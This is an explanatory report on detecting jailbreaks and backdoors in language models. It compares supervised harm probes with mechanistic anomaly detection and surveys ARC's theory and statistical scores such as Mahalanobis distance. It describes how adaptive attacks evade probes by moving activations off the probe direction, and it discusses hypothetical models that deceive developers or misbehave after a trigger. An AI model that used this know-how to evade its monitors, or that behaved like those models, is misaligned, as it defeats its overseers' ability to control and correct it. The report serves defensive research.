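# Mechanistic anomaly detection as an alternative to harm probes in language models

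## What do harm probes and anomaly detectors each look for?

Large language models are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and answer a written prompt one word or word fragment at a time. The companies that offer them to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, but this training does not always work. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the test inputs do not contain the trigger.

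Developers monitor language models while they run, using either the input and output text or the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. Harm probes and mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) both use these internal numbers, but they require different examples from developers. To build a harm probe, developers label examples as harmful or harmless and train a small classifier to tell the two apart from the model's internal numbers. MAD starts from cases where developers trust the model, and flags outputs that the model produces for different internal reasons than in those cases. It requires no examples or definition of harm.

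### Activations and layers

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention mixes information between tokens, a further operation transforms each token's list separately, and the result becomes the input to the next layer. Activations are the numbers that the layers compute. Even a small model produces many of them. Phi-3.5-Vision, one of the open models on which *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) tested a jailbreak detector, has 32 layers and 3,072 numbers per token in each, so a 100-token prompt produces nearly ten million activations.

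Early layers mostly reflect local features such as syntax, while deeper layers reflect meaning (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*). People who build detectors usually pick a layer from the middle of the model or later. The model already computes its activations to answer, so a detector that uses them adds very little computation.

### Building a harm probe

The simplest harm probe is linear. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the recipe for Google DeepMind's detectors of cyberattack requests, and it is short. Take a collection of prompts and give each a label ℓ, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Run every prompt through the model and record the activations at one fixed layer. Average them over the tokens (other researchers keep only the last token), so that each prompt becomes a single list x of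 d numbers. The probe consists of d weights, w, and a constant, b. Its raw score for a prompt is

s = w · x + b

where w · x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products. In geometric terms w is a direction in a space of d dimensions, and s measures how far along that direction the prompt lies. A standard function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1.

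Training consists of adjusting w and b to make the following penalty as small as possible, summed over all the labelled prompts:

−[ℓ log p + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p)]

The penalty is close to zero when p agrees with the label and grows steeply as p approaches the wrong label. Once w and b are fixed, the developer chooses a threshold τ, and the probe flags any prompt whose p exceeds τ. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) chooses τ with a common method that requires only safe prompts. The developer decides what fraction of safe prompts the probe may wrongly flag, then sets τ so that only that fraction scores above it.

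Harm enters this procedure only through the labels. Training makes w capture whatever best separates the prompts labeled 1 from those labeled 0, which may be harmfulness or something that happened to correlate with it in the training data.

Researchers grade such a detector by its recall, false positive rate and AUROC. Suppose a probe gives four jailbreaks scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless prompts scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four jailbreaks, so its recall, the share of truly bad cases it flags, is 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless prompts, so its false positive rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but lowers recall to 50%. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a random bad case scores above a random good one. Here the jailbreak scores higher in 17 of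 the 20 possible pairs of a jailbreak and a harmless prompt, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

AUROC is the most commonly reported metric, but it can make a monitor look better than it is in practice. Harmless prompts vastly outnumber harmful ones in real use, and a 1% false positive rate on a million harmless prompts means 10,000 false alarms. A monitor therefore needs high recall at a very low false positive rate. In *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, probes with a mean AUROC of 0.91 detected only about 43% of the high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. A large language model prompted to do the same task detected about 55%, using roughly a million times as much compute.

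### How well the probes separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts

Harm probes can detect malicious prompts almost perfectly when the test data resembles their training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in an email or document for the model to read). The main probe was a linear classifier on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, at the last token of the user's message. When trained on part of every dataset and tested on the rest, it reached an AUROC of 0.996.

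Fomin then held out each dataset in turn, training the probe on the rest and testing it on the one left out. The AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points, and on one dataset accuracy fell by 25 points. The likely cause is that prompts from one dataset share a format and other telltale features, so a classifier can do well on familiar datasets by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate classifier named the source dataset correctly 89% of the time from the same kind of activations. This shortcut is easiest when a dataset holds only malicious or only harmless prompts, as eleven did, but those datasets do not account for the drop, because Fomin still found a gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed the two. The usual remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, did not close the gap. Still, 0.912 is well above chance, so the probe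 must have picked up something that malicious prompts from different sources have in common.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) also tests whether harm probes respond only to harm. A probe on a middle layer separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.933 and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts. But it also separated two sets of entirely harmless prompts from each other with an AUROC of 0.792, which a probe that detected only harm should not do. A probe on an earlier layer was worse at detecting harm (0.643) and better at separating the harmless sets (0.866).

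Thresholds chosen on one dataset also work poorly on others, for the same reason. The middle-layer probe's threshold was meant to block 1% of a general collection of instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in the harm benchmark. Azov and colleagues saw a smaller increase with their detector, which compares a prompt's activations with those of labelled training prompts and counts how many of the nearest neighbours are malicious. They chose thresholds that kept false positives at or below 0.1% on one dataset, but the rate for Phi-3.5 was 0.5% on new text prompts.

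Kadali and Papalexakis looked for the layers at which jailbreaks begin to differ from ordinary prompts. They compressed the activations of eight models and trained a separate classifier for each layer. The classifiers could distinguish the two kinds of prompt from the early layers onward. This held even in models that had never had safety training and in one whose safety training had been removed, so the classifiers cannot simply be detecting that the model is preparing to refuse. They may partly be detecting style, because most of the jailbreaks in the data told the model to adopt a persona or ignore its rules, and such prompts are recognisable whatever they go on to request.

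### Harm probes in use

Despite these weaknesses, companies deploy harm probes, mostly as a first filter that takes little computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a linear probe screens all the Claude traffic that the system covers. Flagged exchanges go to a stronger stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier that examines both sides of the conversation. The first probe can have a fairly high false positive rate because a flag leads to a second check rather than an immediate refusal. Over one month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% fewer than the company's earlier classifiers. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, people hired or invited to break the system made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy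 that works across many different requests. The system adds about 1% to the computation.

These results are good, but they are for the probe and the classifier combined, and Anthropic does not report the probe's recall separately. The figure of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts also does not measure recall as defined above, because the total includes attempts that failed for other reasons, such as the model's own refusals.

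Google runs probes against cyber misuse in its Gemini models. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the error rate further. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on very long ones until the team changed how the probes combine scores across tokens. OpenAI also uses activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, the news site Diario TI reported in *OpenAI* (2026).

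### From one harm label to many small concepts

Examples of a broad label like "cybercrime" share a topic as well as a kind of harm, so a probe trained on them also fires on harmless text about that topic. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the broad label with 23 narrower concepts. Some describe what the model is doing (creating content, building trust, threatening), some describe what it is telling a person to do (click a link, send money), and some describe the topic. A classifier estimates from the activations which concepts are present at each token, and hand-written logical rules combine them. The rule for phishing requires that the model is creating content and that at least one of three other concepts is present: a directive to click or enter something, a directive to provide something, or the topic of personal information.

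Rozenfeld and colleagues tested this on the open model Mistral-7B with nine kinds of misuse. For each kind, they also used GPT-4.1 to help write 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. GAVEL averaged an AUROC of 0.99 with almost no false positives. A classifier trained on the nine broad categories averaged 0.97 with a false positive rate of 7%, which rose to 35% on phishing. GAVEL was more precise on these conversations, but the same language model generated both the training examples and the test. On one collection of general chat, GAVEL's false positive rate was 8.8%, which is far too high for a filter that refuses outright.

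GAVEL is a more fine-grained harm probe, but it still needs someone to anticipate the misuse, name its components and supply examples of each. It doesn't detect a scam that nobody has written a rule for.

### What an anomaly detector needs instead

An anomaly detector scores how far a case departs from a trusted set of examples, on which developers believe the model behaves normally and for normal reasons. It needs no labelled examples of harm. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) begins much as one would with a probe, by running trusted prompts through a model and recording its activations. A harm probe would then learn a direction that separates two groups, whereas the paper's detectors fit a statistical description to the trusted group alone. A new case gets a high score if its activations fit that description badly. The detector learns only from trusted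 data in the stricter of the paper's two settings, and also has unlabelled test cases in the looser one.

The simplest anomaly detector would average the model's activations over the trusted set and measure how far each new case's activations are from that average. In full mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), a case counts as anomalous only if the model reaches its output for an unusual reason, so an unusual input is not enough. This requires a definition of "unusual reason".

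Backdoors show why an anomaly detector would be useful. Suppose a model writes sound code unless the request contains a certain trigger phrase, in which case it inserts a security hole. A probe trained on jailbreaks and harmful requests was given no examples of this, and the request itself contains nothing harmful. To train a probe to detect the backdoor, developers would need examples containing the trigger, which they could collect only if they already knew what it was. An anomaly detector can work without those examples, as long as the model's computation on the triggered request differs measurably from its computation on ordinary coding requests.

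An anomaly detector instead assumes that its trusted set can be trusted. If examples with the backdoor trigger have slipped into that set, the detector treats the backdoor as part of normal behavior. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested one method and found that detection declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the same trigger. A high anomaly score also doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong. A harmless request of a kind missing from the trusted set may score as high as a malicious one, whereas a harm probe that works as intended should not flag it.

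### The evasion problem

The jailbreaks discussed so far were written without the detector in mind. Evasion means producing the unwanted behaviour while keeping the detector's score below its alarm threshold. A linear probe's score depends on the activations x only through w · x, where w is the probe's weight vector, so changing x at right angles to w does not change the score. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, there are 3,071 independent directions of this kind. Some harmful requests do not move the activations along w, so the probe can miss them. *Before the Last Token* (2026) compared the jailbreaks that a probe caught with those it missed in three models. The caught jailbreaks still lay well along the direction that separates plain harmful prompts from harmless ones, while the missed ones had moved away from it. Only 2.4% to 3.5% of the average difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless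 prompts could affect the probe's score.

A blind spot of this sort remains until the detector changes, so an adversary can search for it. Benchmark recall is an average over prompts that other people wrote, but an adversary can try variations until one works. Recall can therefore be high on ordinary jailbreaks and near zero against a determined opponent. The middle-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 that had been adapted to get past defences. Kramár and colleagues concede that their improvements do not much reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Anthropic is more hopeful, and argues that an attacker can trick a model's output far more easily than its internal representations. Its own testing gives that view some support, at least for a probe followed by a second classifier.

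GAVEL's rules do not remove the difficulty, because harm might still occur without the listed concepts appearing in the activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that a scam without threats, for example, is a weaker scam.

Every detector in these examples uses a fixed definition of harm, whether one direction or 23 concepts, and the adversary tries to do harm that the definition doesn't cover. An anomaly detector doesn't use a definition of harm. Moving the activations away from the harm direction does not help against it, and might even raise the anomaly score if the new activations are unlike any in the trusted set. But a fitted anomaly detector is also a fixed function, with a threshold and a region of low scores around the trusted set, and an adversary could search that region too. This leaves open whether a detector with no concept of harm escapes the evasion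 problem or only changes what the adversary has to imitate.

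## What does it mean for a model to answer for an unusual reason?

Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works to align future AI systems with human interests. ARC wanted to solve a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to extract information that a model represents internally when people cannot check it themselves. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the problem and the proposal through a story about a diamond.

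### The diamond in the vault

Several cameras film a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what they will show over the next hour if the owner follows a given plan, such as locking a door or setting an alarm. The owner could run thousands of plans through the model and pick one for which it predicts that the diamond will still be on camera. But under some plans, a thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras or leave a fake behind. An accurate model would still predict footage that appears to show the diamond.

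The owner can't tell from the predicted image which kind of case this is, but probably could from the model's activations. If the thief's picture hangs slightly crooked, the model can predict the footage correctly only by taking the picture into account. A probe trained on the activations in the same way as a harm probe, but with the labels "diamond safe" and "diamond gone", is unreliable in the most important cases, where tampering succeeds. People label the cases by looking at the footage, so they label successful tampering "safe". A probe that tracks what a person would conclude from the footage therefore fits the labels at least as well as one that tracks the diamond.

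To get around this, Christiano proposes collecting cases in which nobody tampered with anything and finding out why the model predicts a diamond in them. The prediction is very specific. Millions of pixels have to form the right image, the cameras have to agree from different angles, and the object has to stay the same from one moment to the next. Christiano wants an explanation in terms of the model's inputs and weights (the numbers set during training), because knowing that developers trained the model to match reality doesn't help in judging a new case. For a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be roughly that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, and the image stays the same because the arrangement does.

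Now suppose that a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same, but the arrangement of atoms changes, so the usual explanation fails. The image is stable only because the thief built a matching object. The explanation would fail even if the replica were perfect down to the last atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them, but here an enormous disturbance happened to leave their arrangement unchanged. Christiano suggests that if a thief somehow kept the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we could reasonably say the thief hadn't stolen it.

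### Christiano's definition

The general version drops the diamond. Let f be a function that runs the model on an input and expresses one property of the output as a number, such as the predicted probability that the diamond stays on camera. Let D be the trusted set. Over D, f varies around its average, E[f], and this variation has causes inside the model. For a new input x*, take the deviation

f(x*) − E[f]

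and ask how much of it the same causes explain. Say that f averages 0.70 on the trusted cases and comes out at 0.95 for a new plan with a heavier door. If heavier doors raised f in the trusted cases too, and that effect explains 0.24 of the 0.25 increase, the new case is normal. If it explains only 0.02, something else produced most of the increase, and the case is a mechanistic anomaly, whatever that something is.

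So whether a case is an anomaly depends on how the model produces its answer, not on how strange the input looks. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, then a researcher at ARC, gave the example of a model that has learned to add. If it receives larger numbers than it saw in training but adds them by the same procedure, nothing anomalous has happened. He also described an AI journalist covering a coup unlike anything in its training data. The case is normal if the AI describes what its cameras show, as it always does, but anomalous if it makes the story up instead.

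Xu and Filan also discussed a model that checks the date before it acts and behaves well only until day 50. A routine request on day 50 looks like any other. However, the full explanation of the model's good behaviour in training includes that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the check gives a different result, so the explanation no longer holds.

ARC lists similar cases for language models. A model asked whether at least one of two statements is true may answer "yes" because it represents the first as true or because it represents the second as true. If D contains only cases of the first kind, a good detector should flag a "yes" that depends on the second statement, even though the answer is the same and may be correct.

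A large model may have thousands of reasons for the same output, and a few bad ones may occur even in a carefully chosen trusted set. Christiano proposes assuming the worst within limits. Suppose that the diamond appears safe in D for three reasons: nobody tries to steal it (90% of cases), a lock stops the thief (9.99%), or somebody fools the cameras (0.01%). The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they are confident that bad ones account for less than a small share ε, say 0.1%. They consider every group of reasons that together explain at least 1 − ε of the cases (here 99.9%), since any such group could be the full list of good reasons. Two groups qualify in this example, one with all three reasons and one without the camera trick.

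For a new case, the test uses whichever group explains the outcome least well. If the lock stopped a thief, both groups explain why the diamond appears safe, and the case passes. If somebody fooled the cameras, the group that leaves out this trick doesn't explain why the diamond appears safe, and the test flags the case. It does so because the trick is rare, so nobody has to specify that fooling cameras is bad. For the same reason, the test also flags good outcomes with causes rarer than ε. The test works only if the reasons are general mechanisms, because someone who could include or exclude individual cases could make it give any result.

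### Explanations without labels

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain in human terms what the parts of a neural network do. A simplified network shows why an anomaly detector doesn't need such explanations. Suppose the diamond model works in two stages. It first estimates which of three states the vault will be in: diamond present, diamond gone, or diamond gone with a picture in front of the camera. It then converts the state into an image, and the first and third states give the same image.

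A researcher who studies this network only on cases without tampering will find the part that represents "present", the part that represents "gone", and the connections from each to the image. These fully account for the output in the trusted cases. The researcher may also notice a third part, but its purpose is unclear because it never affects the output in these cases. Suppose the thief then puts a picture in front of the camera. The "present" part is inactive, but the predicted image still contains a diamond. The two known parts do not account for this, so the third part must have produced it. The researcher can flag the case without ever having thought of this kind of tampering.

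The test doesn't use the labels, so it works the same without them. The researcher needs only a set of parts and connections that reproduces the network's output on trusted cases. A program could search for such a set automatically and flag any case whose output the set doesn't reproduce, without anyone interpreting the parts. ARC expects explanations of real models to be unreadable anyway. According to its *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since an algorithm will be using it.

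The developers choose only f and the trusted set, and don't have to name concepts as GAVEL's designers do. But they need the bad cases to use some part of the network that the trusted cases don't. If the network had instead learned to predict what a person watching the footage would believe, the same parts would handle a real diamond and a picture of one, and the explanation from the trusted cases would cover both.

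### Heuristic explanations

ARC has to define mathematically what it means for an explanation to account for an output. A proof would be the strictest standard, but Christiano doesn't expect anyone to find such proofs for complex models. ARC instead looks for heuristic explanations, which estimate a network's behaviour from its structure by treating quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them.

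ARC gives the example of a circuit that takes three random bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each of which is 1 half the time. The circuit outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each of these two conditions holds a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives an estimate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The true figure is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both conditions. Accounting for this shared bit corrects the estimate, so the connection belongs in the explanation of how the circuit behaves. An explanation of a language model would have to contain a vast number of such connections. A detector would check whether the connections that explain the model's behaviour on trusted cases also explain its output on a new one.

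Christiano mentions causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, as another possible standard. Researchers replace a model's activations with activations from other inputs that are equivalent under a proposed explanation, then check whether the model's behaviour stays the same. If it changes, the explanation is incomplete.

### Applying the definition to misuse

ARC's examples mostly concern models that deceive their developers or tamper with sensors, not users who misuse a model. But the definition works for any measurable property of the output. Let f measure compliance, for instance how strongly the model favours helping over refusing. Let D consist of ordinary requests with helpful replies, and let x* be a successful jailbreak. The model complies in both cases, and a detector has to determine whether it does so for the same reason.

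Under this definition, a harmful reply is an anomaly only if the model produced it in an unusual way. When a model answers an ordinary request, part of the reason is presumably that nothing in its activations marks the request as one to refuse. Some jailbreaks may leave such a mark in place but keep it from leading to a refusal, perhaps by giving the model a persona that never refuses. The usual reason then doesn't explain why the model complied, so the reply is an anomaly. Other jailbreaks may disguise the request so well that the model represents it as harmless. The model then helps for its usual reason, and even a perfect anomaly detector would let the reply through. It would also miss the replies when someone splits a dangerous project into innocent questions and gets an ordinary answer to each.

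If every reply in D is helpful and the jailbroken reply is just as compliant, f(x*) − E[f] is close to zero, which leaves almost no deviation to explain. Developers could avoid this by adding ordinary refusals to D so that compliance varies. They could also use the test with ε, in which the explanation has to account for the model's compliance as a whole.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* outlines a related scheme in which f is the output of a "catastrophe detector" C, which returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. C could be a team of language models that investigate each output carefully, but a more capable model might still learn to fool it. ARC would look for an explanation of why C normally returns 0, and build an anomaly detector A that returns 1 whenever C returns 0 for some other reason. Training would penalise the larger of C and A, so the model would do well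 only when C returned 0 for the normal reason. For misuse, C could be a classifier that screens replies for harm. The scheme would still rely on a concept of harm, but it would also check why each reply passed the screening.

### Letting a trusted model define the anomaly

Even with a formal notion of explanation, people could disagree about what counts as the same reason. For example, if the vault's defences stop a thief with a technology that never appeared in the trusted cases, it is unclear whether the diamond is safe for the usual reason. ARC often works on an easier problem, safe distillation, in which this question doesn't arise. The developers have a slow model T that they trust, and they train a much faster model U to give the same answers. They worry that U will match T during training and depart from it later. An anomaly is then a case in which U does something that T would not.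 The detector has to find these cases in about the time U takes to answer, so it can't run T each time. In the case of misuse, T could be a system that deliberates at length over whether to help with a request, and U could be the model that the public uses.

This might be possible in principle. U has to compute T's answer in order to match it, so the information should be somewhere in U's activations, but finding it is difficult. One idea is to match parts of U with parts of T that do equivalent work, but there may be no such parts. In chess, T could be a program that searches every possible line of play to the end, which would take an astronomically long time, and U could be a strong neural network. The two would often choose the same move, yet nothing in U would correspond to most of T's search. A language model that answers immediately may also share little with one that writes pages of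 reasoning first. If T can also search the web, an explanation of why the two agree would have to include facts about what is on the web. Safe distillation gives an exact definition of an anomaly, but not a method for detecting one.

### The missing algorithm and ARC's position in 2026

Nobody has an algorithm that finds the explanations this approach requires in a real language model. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* breaks the plan into three tasks: formalising what an explanation is, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a new case falls under one. It identifies the second task as the most likely to fail, since ARC had no simple argument that it should be feasible. Christiano wrote in 2022 that there was a good chance no plan could find these explanations.

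Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, writes about leaving ARC after 15 months, very sceptical that its plans would work. One of Matolcsi's objections is that there is no clear way to decide which facts an explanation of a model may take as given. It has to take some as given because they have no deeper explanation. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the words occur together in its training text. But an explanation that also took it as given that the model behaves well when asked would be useless, because a deceptive model fits that description until it stops behaving well.

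A returning member of ARC replied in 2026 that the group now draws the line between data and computation. Explanations may take facts about the training data as given but must account for everything the model computes from them. They should also use the simplest facts that suffice. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes up a tiny share of a model's parameters, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that selects simple facts would not use it. This answers the objection in principle, but the ARC member concedes that separating facts about the data from the model's own computation is still difficult. ARC has put off testing the idea until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

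Mechanistic anomaly detection has become a lower priority for ARC. In 2024 ARC still described it as the most promising way to tell a model's mechanisms apart. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from 2026 by one of ARC's researchers, lists five ingredients in ARC's plan and marks this one as optional. The researcher writes that nobody has managed to state the idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that probably nobody at ARC could explain in detail how it would work. Many of the researcher's colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold.

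ARC now concentrates on estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights, more accurately than one could by running it on random inputs. It eventually aims to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success in estimating average behaviour for one simple type of network, without running the network. But these networks are untrained, with random weights, so they contain no learned behaviour to explain. ARC regards them as the base case and hopes to work up from there to trained models.

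Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. *Returning to ARC* (2026) gives the group about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The plan assumes that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity. Christiano thinks the first assumption is very likely true but gives the second less than even odds. Christiano still expects explanations to help developers train models on the causes of good results and not just on the results. ARC has done little on this recently because finding any explanations at all will probably be the main bottleneck.

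In the 2022 proposal, Christiano encouraged other researchers to try rougher methods on existing models without waiting for the theory. He recommended backdoors as a test, because whoever plants a backdoor knows which outputs come from a second mechanism. Researchers who use these methods have to replace the explanation with something they can already compute from the model.

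## How is unusual computation scored in practice?

Nobody can yet extract the explanations that Christiano's definition requires, so researchers who build working detectors use statistics instead. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner says they start with a network, a trusted set, and untrusted inputs to sort into normal and anomalous. Jenner adds that anomalous mechanisms have no generally accepted formal definition, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

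To build a detector, developers choose features and a score. Features are numbers computed from the model for each input, and the score is a formula that combines them into one measure of how far the input departs from the trusted set. The simplest features are the activations of one layer. Most scores measure how unusual the model's activations are, which only approximates Christiano's notion of unusual reasons.

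### Mahalanobis distance

The standard score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the average trusted case, relative to how much trusted cases vary in each direction. Developers take the activations x of one layer on the trusted prompts and compute their average, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which lists how much each activation varies and how each pair of activations varies together. The distance of a new case is

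D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The formula is easier to read along the principal components, which are directions in which the trusted cases vary without correlation. Let y₁ be the new case's deviation from the average along one of these directions and λ₁ the variance of trusted cases along it, and so on for all d directions. Then

D² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d

A deviation therefore counts for a lot where trusted cases hardly vary and for little where they vary widely.

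Suppose a layer has only two activations, x₁ and x₂. Their trusted average is (0, 0), their variances are 9 and 1, and they are uncorrelated, so the squared distance from the average is D² = x₁²/9 + x₂². The anomaly detector flags any case with D above 2, and a harm probe flags any case with x₂ above 2.

| Case | Mahalanobis distance | Anomaly detector | Harm probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | √(9/9) = 1 | passes | passes |
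| (0, 3) | √9 = 3 | flags | flags |
| (12, 0) | √(144/9) = 4 | flags | passes |

The cases (3, 0) and (0, 3) have the same Euclidean distance from the average, but a value of 3 is common for the first activation and rare for the second. The case (12, 0) is extreme in a direction that has no effect on the probe. It could be a new kind of harmful or harmless request, and its distance, adjusted for how much each activation usually varies, would be 4 either way.

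Here the anomaly detector flags everything the probe flags, but only because the probe's cut-off lies outside the normal range. If the probe flagged values of the second activation above 1, the case (0, 1.5) would trigger the probe but not the anomaly detector.

Developers can choose a false positive rate and set the distance threshold to match, as they would for a harm probe. If the trusted cases in this example follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions), 13.5% of them lie beyond a distance of 2. Raising the threshold to 3.03 would lower the false positive rate to 1%, but (0, 3) would no longer be flagged.

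Real layers have thousands of activations, which makes a single odd direction hard to notice. With 3,072 activations and a Gaussian distribution, D² averages 3,072 for trusted cases, with a standard deviation of about 78. A case that is ten standard deviations out in one direction and ordinary in all the others has a D² only about 100 above average, and roughly one trusted case in ten scores higher than that. The covariance matrix Σ is also hard to estimate because it has about 4.7 million separate entries. If there are fewer trusted cases than activations, Σ has no inverse, and developers have to restrict the calculation to fewer directions.

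Which directions to keep depends on the anomaly. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) studied a network that classifies photos of animals and vehicles, using pictures of house numbers as anomalies. Classification accuracy was 94% with the nine directions that had the most variance and 21% with the other 503. But the 503 detected house numbers better, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.88 for the nine.

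Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found the opposite for anomalies that resemble the normal data. They treated one collection of everyday photos as normal and a similar collection as anomalous. The anomalies stood out in the 120 directions with the most variance, and the remaining directions mostly added noise. Their solution, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background distance:

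RMD_k(x) = D_k²(x) − D₀²(x)

D_k is the distance from an input to the training images of class k, and D₀ is its distance to all the training images. The detector uses the smallest difference D_k − D₀ over all classes. Directions in which the classes do not differ add about the same amount to both distances, so they cancel out. Subtracting D₀ raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81 on the photos. On requests outside an assistant's supported tasks, it raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.92 with a general-purpose language model, but gave no gain after the model was fine-tuned (trained further) on the task.

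A coding request with a backdoor trigger would presumably be a near anomaly of this kind. A chat model has no classes, so its developers might use the trusted set in place of class k and a broader collection of text as the background. But the relative distance may not help in this setting. The test models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* answer questions correctly when the prompt names one kind of character and follow a faulty rule when it names another, so the normal and anomalous prompts look much alike. In preliminary experiments on these models, a simplified relative distance did worse than the plain distance.

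### Local outlier factor

The Mahalanobis distance treats the trusted set as a single cluster. If half the trusted prompts ask for code and half for poetry, their activations may form two clusters, with the average in the empty space between them. A case near that average gets a low anomaly score even though it resembles nothing in the trusted set.

The local outlier factor avoids this by comparing each case only with its nearest neighbours. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues developed it in *LOF* (2000) for uses such as fraud detection. They quote Hawkins's earlier definition of an outlier as an observation that deviates so much from others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. Activation-based anomaly detectors also infer an unusual cause from an unusual measurement.

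The calculation starts from ordinary distances. Let d(p, o) be the distance between the new case p and a trusted case o, and let K(o) be the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a number that the developer chooses. The reachability distance is

reach(p, o) = max{K(o), d(p, o)}

Taking the larger value evens out chance differences between cases that are very close together. The density around p is 1 divided by the average of reach(p, o) over p's k nearest neighbours. The local outlier factor then compares this density with the neighbours' own:

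LOF(p) = average over the neighbours o of [density(o) / density(p)]

The factor is close to 1 for a case deep inside a cloud. If the new case has an average reachability distance of 4 and each of its neighbours has one of 1, the densities are 0.25 and 1, and the factor is 4. If the neighbours were as spread out as the new case, the factor would be 1. The same distance is therefore anomalous beside a tight cluster but normal within a loose one. However, the detector has to store all the trusted activations and search them for every new case, whereas the Mahalanobis distance needs only μ and Σ.

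### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a small network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to restore the original. Developers can train one on trusted activations alone, so that it becomes good at restoring activations of that kind. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error,

E(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

where x̂ is the restored version, and the double bars with the square mean adding up the squared differences.

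This score can rank cases differently from the Mahalanobis distance. In the two-activation example, a linear autoencoder that compresses each case to one number would keep the first activation, which varies more, and restore the second as 0. The error would be 9 for (0, 3) but 0 for (12, 0), although (12, 0) has the larger Mahalanobis distance. Such an autoencoder detects departures from the usual pattern but misses extreme values that follow it. A nonlinear autoencoder might also restore extreme values badly, but this is not guaranteed.

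A sparse autoencoder describes the activations with a large dictionary of features, of which only a few are active at a time. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the quirky-models paper, expects the active features to be the ones that matter most for explaining the model's behaviour on an input. This suggests a very simple score, which is the number of active features that were never active on trusted data:

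N(x) = number of features j with z_j(x) > 0, but z_j(t) = 0 for every trusted case t

Here z_j is the activity of feature j. A small trusted set leaves out many harmless features, so harmless cases can also score high. The count misses familiar features in a new combination. The quirky-models researchers trained their sparse autoencoders on the original models, before fine-tuning taught the faulty rules, so the dictionary may lack features that arose in fine-tuning.

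These scores may be largely interchangeable. In the quirky-models tests, the performance of the feature count and the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99 across cases. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* points out that all such methods assume that an anomalous mechanism leaves a detectable pattern in the activations.

### Measuring what each component contributed

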